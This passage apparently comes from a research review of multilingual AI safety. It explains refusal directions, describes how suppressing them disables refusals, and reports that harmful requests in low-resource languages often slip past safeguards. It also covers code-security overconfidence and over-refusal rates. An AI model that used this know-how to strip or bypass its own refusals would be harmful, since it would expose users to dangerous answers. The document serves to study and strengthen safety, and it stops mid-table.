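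A fairer test would use weaknesses that need the same fix in every language. Two in the study come close, since both require the program to remove line breaks from user input before writing it to a log or a web header. The models failed nearly every time in all five languages, so these tasks show a common failure but can't show whether secure coding habits carry over from one language to another.

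### Whether models know their code is insecure

An insecure program does less damage if the model warns the user about it. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) asked three models to repair known security flaws in real projects, then to state how likely each repair was to be secure. GPT-4o mini was badly calibrated in all four languages, with an expected calibration error of 0.773 in Python, 0.763 in C, 0.658 in Java and 0.593 in PHP.

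Calibration was worst in Python, even though it is the most widely used of the four languages in model training. As in the refusal tests, though, the tasks differed between languages, so the order may reflect how hard each set of repairs was. A repair also counted as secure only if the project still worked, so some of the overconfidence was about whether the code would run. In C, 91% of GPT-4o mini's repairs were insecure or broke the project, although the model had rated them at least 80% likely to be secure.

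## Measurements of refusal inside models

Researchers can measure whether a model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests, even in languages where it rarely refuses. Models seem to use much the same signal for refusal in all the languages where they refuse reliably. In low-resource languages, the signal is often too weak to trigger a refusal, and in some it may barely exist.

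### How to compute a refusal direction

As a model reads a request, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers (3,584 of them in Qwen2.5 7B). To find a *refusal direction*, researchers record these numbers at one layer, usually at the end of the prompt, for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They average each set and subtract:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

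The score of a new request $x$, with activity $h(x)$, is its projection onto that direction:

$$s(x) = \frac{h(x)\cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Suppose a model's activity consisted of only two numbers. With the invented averages below, the English direction is (5, 5) − (2, 1) = (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Average request | Activity | Score on the English direction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | (5, 5) | 7.0 |
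| Harmless, English | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| Harmful, Swahili | (3, 2.5) | 3.8 |
| Harmless, Swahili | (1, 0) | 0.6 |

Harmful Swahili requests score well above harmless ones, so the model's activity distinguishes the two. But if the model refused only requests that scored above 4.5, halfway between the English averages, it would refuse the typical harmful request in English and answer it in Swahili.

The subtraction picks up every average difference between the two sets, not just harmfulness. If the harmful requests are also longer or blunter, the direction will partly measure length or bluntness. Researchers therefore strengthen or suppress the direction to see whether refusals change.

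### Transfer across 14 languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared refusal directions across languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They machine-translated English requests into 13 other languages to make a data set called PolyRefuse, with 572 harmful test requests per language. They built each direction only from harmful requests that the model tended to refuse, so that the direction would be tied to refusal.

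The refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages. Suppressing the English direction greatly reduced refusals in every language tested. Suppressing the German, Chinese or Thai direction worked about as well, and models then failed to refuse around 90% or more of harmful requests in languages where they had previously refused reliably. Strengthening the direction made models refuse nearly all harmful requests in most languages.

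Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in the set, compared with 1.9% in English. Strengthening the English refusal signal in Gemma 2 9B lowered the share of harmful Yoruba requests it failed to refuse from 58% to 28%. A refusal direction built from Yoruba requests also transferred poorly to most other languages. The "universal" in the paper's title therefore applies only to languages in which a model already refuses well.

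Wang and colleagues think models fail to refuse harmful requests outside English because their internal activity separates harmful from harmless requests less clearly. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when two groups are compact and far apart and close to 0 when they overlap. Llama scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. Yet Llama failed to refuse only 3.5% of harmful German requests, so poor separation on this measure can't be the whole explanation.

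### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with three more languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, first normally and then with the direction from each source language suppressed:

| Suppressed direction | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
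|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The English direction affected refusals in all four languages, while the Bashkir direction hardly affected refusals in English. The Belarusian direction worked almost as well as the English one, and the model refused about three-quarters of harmful requests in Belarusian. How well a model already refuses in the source language seems to matter more than whether that language is low-resource. Belarusian may also benefit from its closeness to Russian, which has far more text.

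The Bashkir and Tajik columns are hard to interpret because the model rarely refused in those languages to begin with. Ivanova corrected for this by dividing each change by the largest increase possible:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $c$ is the share of harmful requests not refused. Because this share has so little room to increase, the formula magnifies small changes. The Belarusian direction raised the Bashkir rate by 1.6 percentage points, which gives a corrected effect of 0.13, although the margin of error includes zero. The Bashkir direction lowered the Bashkir rate by 15.7 points, which gives a corrected effect of −1.30. This is a real decrease where an increase was expected, so the Bashkir direction may have captured something other than refusal.

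Strengthening the English signal is a better test in these languages, because the unrefused share has plenty of room to fall. It fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, compared with a fall from about 25% to 1% in Belarusian. The English signal therefore has a substantial effect even in languages where the model rarely refuses, though the effect is proportionally smaller than in Belarusian.

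Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language, but the results in the table are less clear-cut. Suppressing the Tajik direction raised the share of requests the model didn't refuse from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English, neither of which was near the ceiling. The Tajik direction appears to transfer partially, and the Bashkir direction only to Belarusian.

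Geometric similarity predicted these effects poorly. At the layer tested, the Bashkir and Tajik directions were nearly at right angles to the English one, normally a sign that directions are unrelated. The Bashkir signal aligned better with English several layers later, and the Tajik signal several layers earlier. A comparison at a single layer can therefore miss a signal that is present at other layers.

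The method may also partly explain the weak directions. If researchers build a direction only from requests that a model tends to refuse, they will find few examples in a language where it refuses about one request in ten. The translations are also somewhat uncertain, because the person who checked them relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi and was not a native speaker of the three languages studied.

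### Literal and culturally adapted requests

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English refusal signal survives in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Their data set, LoDNA, pairs literal translations of harmful requests with versions that native speakers adapted to local usage. For each language $\ell$, they computed a harmful-minus-harmless difference, $r_\ell$, and compared it with the English direction, $r_{\text{en}}$:

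$$\text{retained signal} = \frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

In the two-number example above, the Swahili difference is (2, 2.5), so Swahili retains 16/25, or 64%, of the English signal. The real figures for literal translations were much lower:

| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
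| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. Results for the adapted requests were similar. The literal and adapted differences also pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity between 0.95 and 0.996, where 1 means identical directions. Oppong and colleagues infer that the models represent the meaning of the requests but don't connect it to refusal.

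The data don't fully support that inference. Both differences subtract the same harmless average, so they look alike if the harmless requests are very different from both harmful sets. Suppose the difference is (10, 1) for the literal requests and (10, 2) for the adapted ones, and only the second number reflects harmfulness. The harmfulness signal is then twice as strong for the adapted requests, but the cosine similarity is still 0.995. Some pairs of requests were also nearly identical. One adapted Swahili request just replaces *bandia* ("fake") with the loanword *feki*.

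The choice of harmless requests may also explain why so little of the English signal carried over to the other languages. The English requests came from a safety data set, the Twi ones from a collection of translated sentences, and those in the other three languages from general instruction data. The difference between harmful and harmless requests in each language therefore reflects topic and style as well as harmfulness, in a mix that varies by language.

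### Shared safety pathways

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for individual units involved in refusal rather than a single direction. In English and nine other languages, they identified units that contributed to refusals but not to ordinary answers. They then linked units in neighboring layers that tended to be active together or influenced one another. They call these links safety pathways. A language's shared pathways are the ones it has in common with English.

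Languages with more shared pathways had lower attack success rates. To test whether the pathways mattered, the researchers disrupted them and, for comparison, disrupted the same number of random pathways. On one set of translated requests, disrupting the shared pathways raised Llama 3.1 8B's average attack success rate outside English from 31.4% to 52.7%, while disrupting random ones left it almost unchanged at 31.2%. For Qwen3 8B, the rate rose from 32.5% to 91.7% with the shared pathways disrupted and was 32.3% with random ones disrupted.

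The comparison with random pathways is good evidence that models use some of the same pathways to refuse in several languages, but it doesn't show that sharing more pathways makes a model safer in a language. More training data in a language may both increase the pathways it shares with English and make the model refuse more often. The set also contains few very low-resource languages, with Swahili and Nepali among the least resourced.

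### How far the results conflict

The findings of these papers are more consistent than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues mostly tested well-resourced languages, and transfer was already weaker in the one low-resource language they included. Later work on Bashkir and Tajik found the same weakness in another model. The English refusal direction still had a considerable effect in all three languages, so transfer seems to work better from English to a low-resource language than from a low-resource language to English.

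The LoDNA results are harder to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues, who found that harmfulness remains detectable in low-resource languages. Both teams tested Swahili and Amharic in Qwen2.5 7B, at almost the same layer. A negative retained signal means that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones, whereas Aziz and colleagues found that they usually scored higher. Their comparison is fairer because they used translations of the same harmless requests in every language. They also computed the direction from ten well-resourced languages combined, which may have made it less specific to English.

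Even the ordinary refusal rates depend on the grader. Wang and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B refused about 43% of the harmful Yoruba requests in PolyRefuse, while Aziz and colleagues found 67%. One team translated the answers into English for a specialized safety classifier, and the other used GPT-4o mini as the judge.

### Not recognizing a request and not refusing it

A model may answer a harmful request because it doesn't recognize the harm, or because it recognizes the harm but doesn't refuse. In the first case, the model may need to learn more of the language, while in the second it may only need a lower threshold for refusing.

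Aziz and colleagues argue that in most failures the model detects the harm but doesn't refuse. Across three models, refusals of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. The scores still separated harmful from harmless requests well, with an AUROC above 85% in most languages, but harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower, like the Swahili requests in the two-number example. Strengthening the signal restored many refusals, though rarer languages needed a larger increase.

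Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, showed that this result depends on the harmless requests. A request for a recipe is easy to tell from a request for a weapon, whereas a question about killing a computer process shares its vocabulary with a violent one. They trained a classifier on Qwen2.5 7B's activity in English and applied it unchanged to other languages, first with obviously harmless requests and then with look-alikes:

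| Language | AUROC, obviously harmless | AUROC, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 99.7% |
| French | 100% | 99.3% |
| Hindi | 100% | 93.1% |
| Telugu | 99.8% | 79.1% |
| Swahili | 99.1% | 78.6% |
| Amharic | 97.7% | 56.1% |

In Amharic, the classifier did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed the same pattern. The easier test, which uses obviously harmless requests, can be misleading because the two kinds of request also differ in superficial ways, such as length. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 69% on that test, but only 53% with the look-alikes.

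Poor translation may account for some of the decline. Balani and Panda checked this by translating the requests back into English. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had almost equal translation scores, but the AUROC fell by 21 percentage points in Telugu, compared with 4 in Arabic and 2 in Vietnamese. Translation therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though the scores measure overlapping characters and could miss an error in a crucial word. The two tests also used different harmful requests, so the look-alikes were not the only change.

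In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) compared harmful and harmless requests matched for structure and length. They found that harmfulness remained detectable in Swahili but was close to undetectable in the later layers in Yoruba and Zulu. Many failures in moderately resourced languages could therefore plausibly occur because models recognize the harm but do not refuse, while in Amharic, Yoruba and Zulu, models may often fail to recognize the harm.

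The reason harmful requests get through in low-resource languages also depends on the model. Aziz and colleagues built a system that strengthened the refusal signal whenever a classifier judged a request harmful, then examined the harmful requests that still got through in these languages. In Gemma 2 9B, the classifier had wrongly judged 94% of them harmless. In Qwen2.5 7B, it had correctly judged 68% of them harmful, but the stronger signal still didn't produce a refusal. Lowering the classifier's threshold would help with most of Gemma's remaining failures but not with most of Qwen's.

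The refusal rate for harmful requests alone can hide how poorly a model distinguishes them from harmless ones. Before any intervention, Qwen2.5 7B refused 44% of harmful requests in Yoruba but also 40% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between the two. It refused fewer harmful requests in Swahili (23%), but the gap was wider because it refused only 9% of harmless ones.

### What projections cannot prove about behavior

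A high score from a harm detector shows that the model's internal activity on a request resembles its activity on known harmful requests, but the model may still not refuse. The subtitle of *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) is "Harmful-Input Detection Does Not Validate Behavioural Safety". When the paper extended a detector's training from English to ten languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, the detector's average AUROC across four model families fell by only 0.6 percentage points.

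A low score doesn't mean a model will comply either. In the LoDNA study, Hausa retained almost none of the English signal in any model but had the highest average probability of a standard refusal phrase, at 3.6% for literal requests. Swahili, which had the strongest signal in Llama, averaged 0.2%. These probabilities miss refusals in unexpected words or in another language, so they are only a rough measure of behavior.

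Internal measurements also can't show how harmful an answer is. In Belarusian, Qwen2.5 14B failed to refuse about 25% of harmful requests, but the attack success rate was 16%, presumably because some of the unrefused requests got useless or harmless replies.

It can be hard to tell whether a model understood a request, even from the text of its answer. Oppong and colleagues present a Mistral reply to a Swahili request for help selling stolen goods as a case of the model clearly understanding and complying. But they write in their notes on the example that the model failed to understand the literal version of the request and had only a limited understanding of the adapted one. Separating a failure to understand from a failure to refuse requires a direct test of comprehension alongside the internal measurements.

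Outsiders can make these measurements only on models whose internal activity they can access. Most of the models in these studies have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger systems that most people use.

### Truthfulness and confidence

Researchers can use similar methods to study honesty, for example by comparing a model's internal activity on questions it answers correctly and incorrectly. Balani and Panda cite a 2026 study by Datta and colleagues in which hallucination detectors performed worse in low-resource languages, but their performance dropped far less than the models' accuracy on the tasks. If that holds more widely, a model may keep some internal sign that it is wrong even in languages where it performs poorly.

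Zoumpoulidi and colleagues found similar evidence with a classifier they trained to spot unsolvable mathematics problems in three languages. But as with refusal, a signal inside the model helps the user only if it changes the answer.

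## Training in one language and testing in another

If a finished model refuses harmful requests in Swahili, its refusals may have carried over from English, or its developer may have trained it on Swahili examples without saying so. Researchers can separate these explanations by running training experiments in which they choose the languages used for safety or honesty training. Their control is incomplete, since they usually start from a model that a company has already trained on data they can't inspect.

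In the experiments on refusal, training in English transferred to other languages more than most tests of finished models would suggest. An experiment on confidence found that unwanted behavior can transfer too.

### Refusal training in 12 European languages

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) took two Llama 3.1 models whose refusals other developers had removed by deleting the refusal direction, and trained them to refuse again. They used a dataset called RefusEU, which contains machine-generated harmful requests in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer.

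Their training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate model to score answers.

The table shows average attack success rates for different training mixes. The lower-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which all have far more text than Yoruba or Igala.

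| Training languages | Answer pairs | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six higher-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
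| All 12 | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough. The larger model's results support this, since after English-only training it still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training in all 12 languages. But the smaller model gave fewer harmful answers on average across the 12 languages after English-only training (2.5%) than after training in all of them (3.5%), even though English-only training used a twelfth of the data. Even in Slovenian, where the larger model did worst, English-only training cut its rate of harmful answers from 73% to 20%.

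These mixes differ in size as well as language. To compare languages fairly, the researchers also trained the smaller model on one language at a time, with the same number of pairs for each. Some of the resulting attack success rates were:

| Trained in | Tested in English | Spanish | Polish | Slovenian | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Spanish | 6.6% | 0.8% | 6.0% | 6.9% | 23.8% |
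| Polish | 12.0% | 4.7% | 3.4% | 3.6% | 19.6% |
| Slovenian | 18.2% | 8.5% | 10.9% | 1.6% | 18.9% |
| Latvian | 35.0% | 26.1% | 33.0% | 23.7% | 8.1% |

Refusal transferred much better from English to Latvian than from Latvian to English. Ivanova found the same asymmetry with refusal directions in Bashkir. In seven of the 11 non-English languages, including Latvian, training in English worked better than training in the language itself.

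A little English training may have only reactivated an old ability, because the original models had already learned to refuse in several languages before the refusal direction was removed. Teaching refusal to a model that never had it could be harder. The smaller model also often stopped answering in the user's language after English-only training. The share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in the wrong language still avoids harm, but it is less useful to someone who can't read it.

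The quality of the examples also varied by language. When a reviewer checked 100 pairs per language, 93 of the rejected English answers were dangerous, but only 57 of the German ones were. The Polish and Spanish examples scored about as well as the English ones, so weak examples can't explain all of English's advantage.

The training did little harm to general ability. Average scores on a multilingual knowledge test fell by at most 0.3 percentage points, although the smaller model's writing got worse in the lower-resource languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not test over-refusal. This omission matters because the preferred answer in every RefusEU pair is a refusal, so the data contain no examples of when a model should help. The knowledge test would detect a model that refused everything, but not one that refused ordinary questions about medicines or knives.

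### Teaching a model from its own English behavior

Qin and colleagues developed a method that needs no example answers. They make two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student might receive a harmful request in Bengali. The teacher receives the same request, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's. This is called self-distillation because the model learns from its own behavior under more favorable conditions.

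In the *on-policy* version, the student writes the answer and the teacher's probabilities correct it token by token. In the *off-policy* version, the teacher writes the answer. Both give more weight to tokens where the teacher is sure and the student disagrees:

$$w_t = (1 - H_t)\,\bigl(1 - p_S(y_t^*)\bigr)$$

$H_t$ is the teacher's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and $p_S(y_t^*)$ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's top token. If the teacher's uncertainty is 0.1 and the student gives that token a 20% probability, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the student gives it 95% instead, the weight is 0.045. The method then rescales the weights over the whole answer. The weighting helps a little, lowering Llama 3's average failure rate from 3.3% to 2.0%, but most of the improvement comes from the teacher.

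The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The tests used MultiJail's ten languages, six of which were not in the training data. These are average failure rates, which again count both unsafe and invalid answers:

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22% | 21% | 20% | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers | 26% | 8% | 16% | 17% |
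| DPO | 19% | 8% | 14% | 20% |
| Five other forms of preference training | 17–19% | 6–11% | 12–14% | 19–21% |
| Strengthening the refusal direction | 21% | 22% | 20% | 24% |
| Asking the model to check its own answer | 23% | 16% | 18% | 22% |
| Training on the model's translated English answers | 11% | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Matching English preferences between safe and unsafe answers | 20% | 12% | 15% | 12% |
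| Self-distillation, off-policy | 9% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Self-distillation, on-policy | 2% | 2% | 6% | 10% |

The averages hide some serious failures of ordinary fine-tuning. None of the languages below were in the training data:

| Model and language | Before | Fine-tuning on safe answers | DPO | Self-distillation, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Thai | 51% | 96% | 50% | 8% |
| Llama 2, Swahili | 32% | 95% | 24% | 3% |
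| Llama 3, Swahili | 70% | 51% | 53% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5, Swahili | 99% | 99% | 97% | 33% |
| Qwen3, Swahili | 95% | 96% | 95% | 68% |
| Qwen3, Javanese | 20% | 36% | 23% | 17% |

Llama 3's improvement in Swahili is evidence against the idea that weak pretraining always limits safety training. The model could evidently process Swahili well enough to refuse, but it needed training that connected its Swahili to its English behavior. Giving Llama 3 the teacher's extra information without any training lowered its average failure rate from 21% to 4%.

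By contrast, most of Qwen2.5's remaining 33% failure rate in Swahili came from invalid answers, which accounted for 28 points, while unsafe answers accounted for only 6 (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). Safety training can't do much about invalid or meaningless answers. In one example, the trained Qwen3 recognized in its English reasoning that a request was harmful, then wrote a meaningless reply in Swahili.

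Some competing methods also damaged the models' general abilities, which failure rates don't measure. Fine-tuning lowered Llama 3's score on a four-option knowledge test from 48% to 18%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The best preference method for Llama 3, with a failure rate of 6%, lowered the score to 23%. Models this damaged may give fewer harmful answers partly because they no longer answer properly at all. On-policy self-distillation left the score at 48% and slightly improved Llama 3's performance in mathematics.

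The student's results depend heavily on what the teacher is shown. When Qin and colleagues gave Llama 3's teacher a ready-made refusal in place of the English request and reasoning instruction, the average failure rate was 12%, and the knowledge score fell to 19%. They suggest that the student learned to produce refusals without learning when to refuse. Giving the teacher only the English request or only the reasoning instruction also produced worse results than giving it both.

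Despite this concern about shortcuts, the paper mentions tests on harmless requests but gives no refusal rates for them. Its tables cover only harmful requests and general ability. A model could keep its scores in mathematics and general knowledge while becoming too cautious about anything that sounds dangerous.

The method also depends on the model behaving well in at least one language, because a model with poor safeguards in every language would have no good behavior to transfer. The source language does not have to be English, since using Chinese instead for Qwen3 raised the average failure rate only from 10% to 12%.

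### Templates for 60 languages

Harmful requests are hard to translate on a large scale because capable models often refuse. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, avoid these refusals by having a model replace the harmful words with labeled blanks, such as "illicit substance", and translate the harmless template that remains. The same model then fills in the blanks in the target language.

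The same template can produce a translation of the original request when filled with harmful terms, a version adapted to the culture when filled with local groups, events or institutions, and an ordinary request with nearly the same wording when filled with harmless terms. For instance, a question about where to buy an illegal drug might become one about where to buy a spice. Other models check the results at several stages.

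Neuwinger and colleagues produced more than a million training prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 English requests. A separate test set covers 60 languages, so at least 16 of the test languages have no training prompts. They report that training on the data made models more resistant to attacks and reduced over-refusal in multilingual tests.

This is the only refusal method here with a direct measurement of over-refusal, which matters because a model can rarely give harmful answers and still refuse many harmless requests. Without this training, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of translated requests in one test, but refused 32% of the harmless counterparts. The true over-refusal rate may be lower, because some requests labeled "harmless" still sounded dangerous to native or fluent speakers, who agreed with just 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, compared with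 91% of the "harmful" ones.

Another approach trains a model to behave consistently across languages. Qin and colleagues cite *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (ICLR 2026) as an example. The method needs no safe answers in low-resource languages, but it still relies on safe answers in English.

### Overconfidence that spreads between languages

*Instruction tuning* is the part of post-training that uses example answers to teach a model to follow requests. The best training experiment on honesty is in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (January 2026), which reported that instruction tuning can make models overconfident even in languages missing from the examples.

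The researchers tuned each of three base models, with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, on three datasets. They then gave the models the same multiple-choice questions in 42 languages and a second test in 29. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the option it chose.

Gemma 2 2B shows the problem most clearly. Tuning it on the OpenHermes dataset made it much more confident in its Yoruba answers, but its accuracy stayed little better than guessing, rising only from 27.6% to 29.6%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) therefore rose from 6.8% to 24.0%.

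A possible remedy is *label smoothing*, which changes what a model aims for during training. Normally, the target gives 100% probability to the right token and none to the others. Label smoothing takes a small share of probability, $\beta$, and spreads it evenly over all $K$ possible tokens:

$$\text{target for token } k = (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{1}[k \text{ is right}] + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

With four possible tokens and $\beta = 0.1$, the right token's target is 92.5% and each wrong token's is 2.5%. Suppose a model's confidence in the right token rises from 92.5% to 99.9%, with the rest divided equally among the wrong tokens. Its penalty falls from 0.078 to 0.001 in ordinary training but rises from 0.35 to 0.60 with smoothing, so with smoothing the model does better by staying at 92.5%. The same principle applies to real models, which choose among many thousands of tokens.

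The table shows ECE on the 42-language test for every model and dataset. Each cell gives the value before tuning, after ordinary tuning, and after tuning with 10% smoothing:

| Model | Tuning data | English ECE | Yoruba ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | OpenHermes | 3.2% → 31.1% → 4.5% | 6.8% → 24.0% → 6.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Tulu 3 | 3.2% → 17.4% → 4.3% | 6.8% → 11.0% → 5.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Alpaca | 3.2% → 24.9% → 13.9% | 6.8% → 14.1% → 14.9% |
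| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes | 2.2% → 7.1% → 2.2% | 6.9% → 6.4% → 6.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Tulu 3 | 2.2% → 11.0% → 9.5% | 6.9% → 5.6% → 4.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Alpaca | 2.2% → 23.4% → 15.8% | 6.9% → 17.6% → 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenHermes | 2.0% → 7.4% → 1.4% | 5.2% → 5.4% → 6.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3 | 2.0% → 9.2% → 4.9% | 5.2% → 5.7% → 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 2.0% → 13.5% → 8.0% | 5.2% → 11.3% → 9.8% |

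Ordinary tuning raised ECE more in English than in Yoruba in all nine cases, so the harm was not specific to low-resource languages. For Mistral, ECE fell slightly in Yoruba with two of the datasets. But tuning usually also improved accuracy in English. Gemma's rose by nearly seven points with OpenHermes, so at least some of its extra confidence was justified.

Smoothing improved calibration in all nine cases in English and in seven of the nine in Yoruba. Averaged over the 42 languages, it improved calibration for every model on every dataset and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. According to the researchers, the tuning data contained no Yoruba, so both the overconfidence and much of the improvement from smoothing had transferred from other languages.

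Some languages still need separate checks. Smoothing made calibration worse in Amharic for Mistral tuned on Alpaca, with ECE rising from 14.4% without smoothing to 20.4% with 10% smoothing and 32.1% with 20%, although it helped the same model in Yoruba. The experiment used only multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show whether smoothing changes the confidence a model expresses in words.

### Rare programming languages

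Training a model on a rare programming language can make its code more accurate without making the model more honest. Giagnorio and colleagues trained models further on Gleam and MoonBit, but they measured only how many programs worked. They didn't measure whether the models became more or less confident in the programs that still failed, or whether they invented fewer functions. If instruction tuning can raise a model's confidence in its Yoruba answers much faster than their accuracy, training on a small amount of Gleam code might do the same for its Gleam programs.

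Researchers could test transfer by adapting Spracklen and colleagues' training against invented packages. They could train a model on Python answers with no invented packages, then count the invented packages in its Ruby and Rust answers.

### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ most in the data they need and in what their developers checked:

| Method | Data needed | Result in a weak language | Known side effects | Over-refusal tested |
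|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-only DPO, Llama 3.1 70B | 2,889 answer pairs | Slovenian attack success: 73% → 20% | Almost no loss of general knowledge | No |
| 12-language DPO, Llama 3.1 70B | 34,668 answer pairs | Slovenian attack success: 73% → 1.5% | Almost no loss of general knowledge | No |
| On-policy self-distillation, Llama 3 8B | 2,800 requests in each of four languages, no answers | Swahili failures: 70% → 4% | Longer training | No |
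| Templates | 2,500 English requests, plus models to expand and check them | Better resistance overall | Less over-refusal | Yes |
| Label smoothing, Gemma 2 2B on OpenHermes | No extra data | Yoruba ECE: 24.0% → 6.5% | Slightly lower accuracy; worse calibration in some cases | Not applicable |

The failure rates in Swahili include nonsense, while the Slovenian rates count only harmful answers, so the table doesn't show which method is safest.

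Self-distillation looks the most practical for a language with few skilled annotators. Qin and colleagues put the cost of generating training answers with GPT-4o at $650 for fine-tuning and $1,200 for preference training (DPO), which their own method avoids. But self-distillation needs accurate translations of the requests, and a full round of training took two to three times as long as fine-tuning. The extra time doesn't explain the better results, because with only 30 minutes of training on one processor, Llama 3's average failure rate was 3% with self-distillation, 11% with DPO and 12% with fine-tuning.

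Multilingual DPO may be enough, at least for larger models, if good answers already exist in the target languages. With either method, developers would still need to add harmless requests to both the training data and the tests.

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. The self-distillation and calibration experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the one direct comparison of sizes suggests that the results may not hold for larger models. After English-only training, attacks in the lower-resource European languages succeeded 3% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 9% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version.

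## What developers report and what deployed use shows

Outside researchers can rarely train or inspect a company's largest models, so much of the evidence about those models comes from the developers. A developer usually publishes a *system card* with each major release, describing how it tested the model. Anthropic's recent publications report knowledge tests in far more languages than refusal tests, and its broadest check for dishonest behavior is mostly in English.

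### Seven languages for refusal and 42 for knowledge

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes these tests:

| Test | What it measures | Languages | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Harmless response rate | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Russian | One figure for all seven |
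| Harmless requests on sensitive subjects | Over-refusal | The same seven | One figure for all seven |
| Behavioral audit | Dishonesty and other misconduct | Mostly English | One score per behavior |
| Global MMLU | General knowledge | 42, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa | Average accuracy of 94.0% |
| MILU | Knowledge, including local culture | English and ten Indian languages | Average accuracy of 93.0% |

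The refusal tests cover seven languages, so they omit at least 35 of the 42 in the general knowledge test. Hindi is the only one of MILU's ten Indian languages they include. None of the seven is among the languages with the least data.

Safety tests take more work to run in many languages, which probably explains much of the difference. Global MMLU is a public set of multiple-choice questions, so grading an answer in Yoruba only means comparing a letter with the answer key. Testing a harmful request requires a checked translation and a judge that can recognize both harm and refusal in the language, which the model judge in the joint government exercise often failed to do. But the extra work doesn't explain why developers pool results across languages, since a developer that has run a test in seven languages already has a figure for each.

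The refusal tests cover 16 policy areas. Anthropic ran them through its API, the service that other companies use to build products on its models, and again with the instructions it gives the model on claude.ai, its own chat site:

| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
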